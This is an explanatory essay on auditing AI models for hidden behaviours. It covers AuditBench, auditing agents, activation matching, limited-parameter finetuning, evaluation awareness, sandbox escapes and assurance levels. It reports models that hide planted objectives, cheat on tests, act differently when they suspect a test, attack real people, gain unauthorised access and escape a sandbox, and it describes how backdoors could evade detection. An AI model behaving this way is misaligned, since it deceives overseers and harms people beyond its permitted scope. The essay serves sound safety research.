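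Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which is encouraging, but they were looking for one objective in one model, and human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Researchers therefore began to use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, though ten is too small a sample to estimate its detection rate precisely. It also found behaviours that nobody had planted, such as the "spiritual bliss" attractor state described in the published safety report for Claude 4.

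### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench has a much larger set of models for agents to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Some, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversations. Others appear only under particular conditions. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another is the model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

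The researchers planted each of fourteen behaviours by training models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. Each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method produced one model, for a total of 56.

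The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the target model, and in most runs it also has one extra tool. At the end it must name ten candidate behaviours, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them matches the planted one. The researchers ran this 16 times for each target and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
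|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from fixed scenarios (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |

The best tools all make the target model write something other than an ordinary reply. Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue a raw passage. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its reply to start with chosen words. These tools helped only when another language model wrote a wide variety of inputs for them. When the agent wrote the inputs itself, it succeeded in 34.5–35.0% of runs, about the same as with chat alone.

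User sampling, in which the target model writes the user's messages, exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers that the agent rarely found by chatting. The model produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so nobody had to list that scenario in advance. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

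However, the 58.0% for text completion depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. On models trained on documents, the tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs, perhaps because those models tend to reproduce such documents when they continue raw text. On models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. A disposition that emerges during ordinary training might leave no documents to reproduce, so the lower figure could be the better guide to a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which type of model best represents future ones, and that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise more diffusely.

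Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in individual cases. For example, one model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

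In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the autoencoder. The target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. One of the features the autoencoder picked out represented the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. An engineer reading a feature dictionary also has to work out which behavior a relevant feature points to.

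### What the success rates leave out

The agent's instructions were to identify the planted behaviour, which implied that there was one. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is one, and this may matter, since a warning in the dog-breed experiment made some participants more suspicious of a faulty model. The agent also had ten guesses and could not answer that the model had no planted behaviour. It might guess "flatters the user" for many models, including normal ones. The success rates come only from models with a planted behaviour, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

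Even if such an agent never raised false alarms, an empty result would be modest evidence that a model has no hidden disposition. If a developer starts from a 20% probability of one, an empty result lowers it to 9.5% when the agent's detection rate is 58%, and only to about 16% when the rate is 22%.

One smaller test did include normal models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's audit methods would catch models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. Three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence about concealed sabotage. In a harder test from May 2026, Lamerton and Roger found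 that black-box audits missed a narrow planted loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it favoured.

### When the scenarios are fixed in advance

The closest parallel to a finite concept list is Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. Petri turns written instructions called seeds, each describing a situation to explore, into conversations with the target model, then rates how concerning and how bizarre each conversation was. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on every target with the same 106 seeds and gave the agent the 50 highest-rated transcripts.

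With these transcripts, the agent did slightly worse overall than with chat alone, at 30.9% compared with 35.5%, but the results varied widely between behaviours. For models that defer to users who are wrong, the agent identified the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and only 17 without it. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the figures were 37 with Petri and 60 without. The seeds largely focused on high-stakes opportunities for sabotage and were not designed to cover every kind of bad behaviour.

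Gaps in the seeds cannot fully explain why the agent did worse on animal welfare, because it could still chat with the target. But agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. A fixed list can therefore weaken an audit both through what it leaves out and by drawing the auditor's attention away from what she would otherwise have tried.

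The transcripts sometimes showed the planted behaviour. One model became drastically more peppy as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

These figures are for the first version of Petri and its default seeds. Auditors can write their own seeds, but each covers only a situation someone thought of.

### Searching without naming the behaviour

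Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to avoid naming either the behaviour or the condition that triggers it. The auditor needs the suspect model's activations and a second, public model that she believes to be clean. She then takes four steps:

1. She runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts and records its activations.
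2. She trains the clean model to produce the same activations on those prompts.
3. She gives both models a new, varied set of prompts and measures how much their activations differ on each.
4. She reads the prompts with the largest differences.

One version of the score adds up the differences in direction over all layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(m_l(x),\, r_l(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $m_l(x)$ denotes the suspect's activations for prompt $x$ at layer $l$, and $r_l(x)$ denotes the matched model's. If the activations at one layer are (1, 0) in the suspect and (0.8, 0.6) in the matched model, their cosine similarity is 0.8 and the layer adds 0.2 to the score.

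If none of the 10,000 prompts triggers the hidden behaviour, the clean model learns to imitate everything except that behaviour. The remaining difference between the two models is a residual, like the one a concept list leaves. The auditor hopes this difference will be large both on prompts that trigger the behaviour and on prompts that resemble them. She could then find prompts close to the trigger without finding the exact trigger.

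Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on 12 suspect models. Eight had a planted backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. One of these models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentions the books. Every model was tested on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. For that model, prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts expressing an obsession with some fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the ranking could plausibly guess the trigger.

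The researchers also scored how well each ranking put relevant groups near the top, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets roughly 0.15 to 0.3. The rankings for the eight models with backdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.85. The ranking for a model that deliberately fails multiple-choice questions unless it receives a password scored 0.87, largely because multiple-choice prompts of any kind stood out.

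Results were weaker for two publicly released Chinese models, which the researchers examined for political censorship. These scored 0.30 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order. For the second model, neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten. These are the only two audited models in which nobody had planted a behaviour for research, so the method may be less sensitive to natural dispositions than the backdoor results suggest. Haselhorst and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether anyone installed the censorship deliberately.

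The 518 groups are another implicit list. A language model generated most of them without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers added a few by hand that lie close to a trigger. These additions matter most for a model trained to cheat on coding tests, where the ranking was perfect. Haselhorst and colleagues advise readers to discount that result because only one group was relevant and the model's training had concentrated on that area. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no ordinary prompt resembles it, so the method has little evidence to use.

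Common behaviours can go undetected too. If the hidden behaviour also appears on some of the 10,000 ordinary prompts, the clean model learns to imitate it and the difference between the two models disappears, so a model that flatters everyone would pass.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether a developer could evade the method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Without this training, the backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter prompts ranked first. At the strongest setting, the backdoor worked only 13% of the time and the prompts fell to 86th. The researchers conclude that hiding the signal ruins the behaviour, but at a milder setting the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the prompts ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed them. The researchers call this part of their analysis preliminary,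 and they write of the method as a whole that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Searching with examples of the behaviour

An auditor may be able to describe a behaviour without knowing when it appears. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this case in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and briefly trains the model on them, changing only a small random share of the adjustable parameters, typically 3–25%. A model that already has the disposition should pick up the behaviour more easily than one that doesn't.

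To compare models and behaviours, the researchers divide the result by what unrestricted training achieves:

$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after limited training}}{\text{behaviour score after full training}}$$

If limited training brings a model to a score of 40 and full training brings it to 80, $R$ is 0.5. The share of parameters has to be in the right range, because no model learns anything if it is too small and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large.

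Kane and colleagues first planted a different behaviour in each of five language models, such as endorsing flawed arguments or leaving out obvious risks. Each model showed its behaviour only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten ways of provoking the models failed to distinguish them from control models that lacked the behaviour. After 5% of the parameters were trained, each of the five models showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did.

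An auditor usually has no control model, so the researchers also compared the five models with one another. Four of them learned their own hidden behaviour much more readily than the other models' behaviours. The fifth, which left tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own behaviour.

The examples do not have to match the disposition exactly. Kane and colleagues tested seven smaller AuditBench models, trained on demonstrations and given the stronger concealment training, the combination on which the investigator agent had been least successful with the larger models. For the model that was sceptical of AI laws, they used examples that dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid release. The method separated all seven from the original model. However, the researchers had chosen these seven partly because they showed their planted behaviour clearly, which may have made the task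 easier.

The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier automated search through prompts had found that the open model Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. The same search found no prompts that made it produce angry outbursts or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

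This agrees with the earlier search, but there is another possible explanation. Safety training probably makes the model resist recommending drugs more than making false claims about code, so it might have learned the false claims faster even without an existing tendency to make them. Comparing a model that has a tendency with models that lack it helps to rule this out. Kane and colleagues did this for Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations. Gemma 3 needed training on 15–25% of its parameters to reach nearly the level of distress that full training produced, while two models without the tendency did not reach that level with 25%.

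They do not establish how often the method misses a disposition or raises a false alarm, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. A positive result also doesn't show when the behaviour appears. The main limit is that each set of examples tests one candidate behaviour, so the auditor is again working from a list, now of behaviours instead of scenarios. Activation matching needs no description of the behaviour, but it does need prompts close to the trigger. A disposition could escape both methods if nobody thinks of the behaviour and no test prompt comes near its trigger.

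### When the model recognises the test

Every scenario in an audit is a test. If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, adding scenarios won't reveal the difference, just as the engineer could not learn about the tag from films that all carry it. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, warns that a system able both to deceive and to recognise tests could appear benign in evaluations and act differently once people use it.

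Current models often consider that they might be in an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the idea. Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, gives a figure that comes closer to measuring the effect. An investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal state in audit transcripts, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports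 that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, an audit of 500 scenarios will show two failures on average, compared with 50 in 500 situations it takes to be real. The rule of three and similar bounds would not reveal this difference, because they apply only to inputs like those in the audit. The AISI figure does not show that any real model behaves this way.

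An auditor can check for the effect by changing whether a model represents the scenario as a test while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed. This applies the test for reliance to the cue "this is a test". *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes an early version in which researchers edited the written reasoning of models trained to be less deceptive. Removing signs of test awareness raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

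Newer models differ widely in how they respond to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with or without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. An explicit announcement is also an unusual cue. Models may recognise tests from subtler signs, and an auditor cannot edit signs that nobody has identified.

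Test awareness does not always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests checked how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

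A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning it would respect in real use. This makes test results hard to correct, because the auditor would need to know what the model thought each scenario was testing. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, partly to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so in its reasoning.

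A model can also be wrong about what is a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

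Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In other tests, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI did not conclude that they never would, because it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models had recognised the evaluation and changed their behaviour.

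## How should an audit report state what it did not examine?

AISI stated the limits of its finding about sabotage. Without them, readers could have taken the finding to mean that the models would never sabotage research. Auditors and developers are still working out how to state such limits in their reports.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Each level describes how confident the auditor is in her conclusions. The paper lists the evidence each level requires and what the auditor still could not detect.

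| Level | Evidence | What the audit cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Typically a few weeks of querying several versions of a system, plus a few internal documents | Abilities that only sophisticated prompting reveals, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months of work with logs, safety documents and staff interviews, including repeats of some of the company's own tests | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
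| 3. High | Several years of full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, collusion between several parties, tampering by hardware suppliers |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Completely new ways of evading the checks, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At the first level, the auditor largely takes the company's word. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the fourth level, she assumes the company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult at best and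 the fourth infeasible.

Most of the blind spots in the table concern what a company might hide, but nobody is deceiving the engineer. She could have every weight of her knee network and every training film and still not think of the hospital tag. Brundage and colleagues partly recognise this problem at the third level, where the remaining uncertainties include unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. But an assurance level mainly indicates how far to trust the evidence, so readers also need to know which behaviours and conditions the auditor looked for.

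The paper also asks auditors to list any risks or information they excluded and explain why, for example because the company denied access. It warns against "abstraction errors", in which someone treats a finding about one part as a finding about the whole. These errors can arise when the surrounding system changes. If an auditor tests the knee network on cropped films and the hospital later stops cropping them, her result no longer covers the system in use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those conditions change.

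### How developers and evaluators word a negative finding

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an unusually full account of one audit's scope. An investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions with the audited model, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots, including very long tasks, languages other than English, work with other AI agents, and tasks that can't be completed without breaking out of a sandbox.

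These figures let a reader work out roughly how rare a behaviour could be and still escape detection. If none of the 4,100 sessions showed some behaviour, the rule of three would put its rate below about 1 in 1,400. But many scenarios were used twice. If two sessions with the same scenario always turned out the same way, there would be only 2,100 independent trials, and the bound would be 1 in 700. Either bound applies only to situations like those on the list, and only to behaviour that the judging model recognises.

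Anthropic also had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft with the company's internal discussions. The review found the draft accurate but identified some known gaps missing from its list of blind spots, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of investigations could characterise behaviours that rare, so it regards the gap as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests, not a temporary blind spot. That may be true, but it is a reason to list the gap, because readers need to know about limits that more testing won't remove.

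Summaries tend to give less detail than full reports. Anthropic writes in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and that it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Both phrases correctly avoid claiming that the capability or jailbreak does not exist. But the paragraph containing them omits how many attempts testers made and how skilled they were, so someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the search was thorough or brief.

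METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, puts more of this information beside its conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. It was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. It dates its observations to September 23 and says they rest on API access and some information from Anthropic. It also discloses that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

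A negative finding also depends on which cases the search included. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, and that one of those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

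Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Because Anthropic describes both stages, readers can see that Claude never reviewed about 472 million transcripts. They can also see that finding all four known incidents proves little, since that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%, even if the four were typical of what the search might have missed.

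Evaluators can directly estimate how much a detector misses. When AISI used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests, it checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified. It presents the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a bolder claim about problems that nobody has found. Anthropic argues that the model is "very unlikely" to have unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it affects the model's behaviour generally. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the company claims only that the expected harm is low. The distinction is sensible because an audit has many chances to notice pervasive misalignment but may never create the conditions that trigger a narrow form. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and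 that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

Outside testing shows that these limits matter in practice. Anthropic acknowledges in the Fable 5.1 system card that external evaluators, not the internal evaluations described there, caught several recent cases of concerning behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's cybersecurity test.

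Even a published number can be hard to use. cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how often Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised that it was in an audit. Some outside groups now review system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on transparency and verifiability.

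### Rewriting "no shortcuts were found"

Suppose the engineer's auditor has written "no shortcuts were found" about the knee network. The sentence doesn't say where she looked or what she could have seen. With invented but realistic numbers, she could replace it with this:

> The auditor tested version 3 of the network on films taken at one hospital between 2023 and 2025. She edited six listed cues into or out of films: side markers, date stamps, black borders, metal implants, brightness and contrast. She also clustered heatmaps from 3,000 films, which suggested nine more cues, and tested those in the same way. She used 600 new, randomly chosen films for each cue, and no edit changed a diagnosis. With 95% confidence, none of the 15 edits would change more than 1% of diagnoses on films from this hospital. The average score for "severe" did not change significantly either, and the test had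 an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.08 for any one cue. Ten clinical concepts reproduced the network's diagnosis on 93% of films. The other 7% are unexplained, and unlisted cues may also affect the 93%. The heatmap search found seven of ten shortcuts planted in other networks. The auditor did not test other hospitals, combinations of cues, or faint patterns spread across a whole film.

The 1% comes from the number of films and the number of cues. For a single cue, no changes in 600 films would give an upper bound of 0.5%. To be 95% confident about all 15 at once, she divides the 5% chance of error by 15 and solves

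$$(1-p)^{600} = \frac{0.05}{15}$$

This gives a $p$ of 0.95%, which she rounds up.

A cue could also raise every score slightly without changing any diagnosis, and at another hospital that might be enough to tip some films over the threshold. The auditor therefore gives the smallest average change in score that she would probably have noticed. If the effect of an edit varies between films with a standard deviation of 0.5, that change is

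$$(2.94 + 0.84) \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{600}} \approx 0.08$$

The 2.94 is the threshold for statistical significance after allowing for 15 tests, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it. With only 60 films per cue, the smallest detectable change would be about 0.24. Two auditors could both report "no significant effect" even though one could have missed an effect three times as large as the other could.

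The 7% comes from a version of the completeness score that compares predictions made from the concepts with the network's own predictions. The claim includes a warning about the other 93% because a listed concept can stand in for an unlisted cue.

The new version is much longer, but it would help the clinic that tags every film. Its staff could see that nobody had tested the network on films from a clinic like theirs, and could ask for a test before using it. They would also know to ask for another test if the developer replaced version 3.

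### How much assurance is enough?

People disagree about whether a claim like this, combined with monitoring after release, is enough. Brundage and colleagues think that lower levels of assurance may be appropriate where an error in the audit would do less harm, because the extra confidence would not justify a deeper audit. They also recommend continuously monitoring fast-changing parts of a system, since a finding can become misleading within days. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) supports the second point, concluding that audits of the model itself give the strongest direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but that their assurance goes out of date fastest.

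Monitoring can reveal a shortcut that nobody has named. If 40% of the patients at the tagging clinic have arthritis but the network diagnoses it in every patient, the staff could notice within a day, without knowing anything about tags. A cue that causes one wrong diagnosis in 1,000 would be much harder to notice, especially if nobody checks the network's answers against later evidence. Language models may also behave in ways that make monitoring less effective. In December 2026, AISI warned that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

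Others, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in 2019, have argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Anthropic's remark about rare behaviours gives another reason for restricting a system or proving something about it. If no feasible number of tests can characterise a behaviour, and its first occurrence could be catastrophic, then more testing won't be enough and monitoring may come too late. A proof over a bounded set of inputs covers every input in that set, including those nobody would have tested.

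Brundage and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that a very sceptical party would not rely even on a third-level audit when the stakes are very high, and suggest that the fourth level might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The formally verified tools at that level protect the records of what a company trained and ran, but they do not prove that a model behaves well. An auditor could be sure which model she was examining and still not know all its dispositions.

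Restrictions and proofs have drawbacks. Verifying one small image can take over an hour, and a model limited to named concepts may lose accuracy or leak information through them. Because users can type anything into a general-purpose language model, restricting what the model can do is usually more practical than restricting what it can read. That works only if the designers have found every way around the restrictions. Anthropic describes a test in which Fable 5.1 ran inside a sandbox but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach.

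Much of the disagreement is about whether people can notice a failure and undo it in time. A wrong arthritis grade usually leaves time for a second opinion, so a scoped claim and good monitoring may be enough for the knee network. Some restrictions, such as cropping the margins of every film, take so little effort that they may be worth adding even when the stakes are low.
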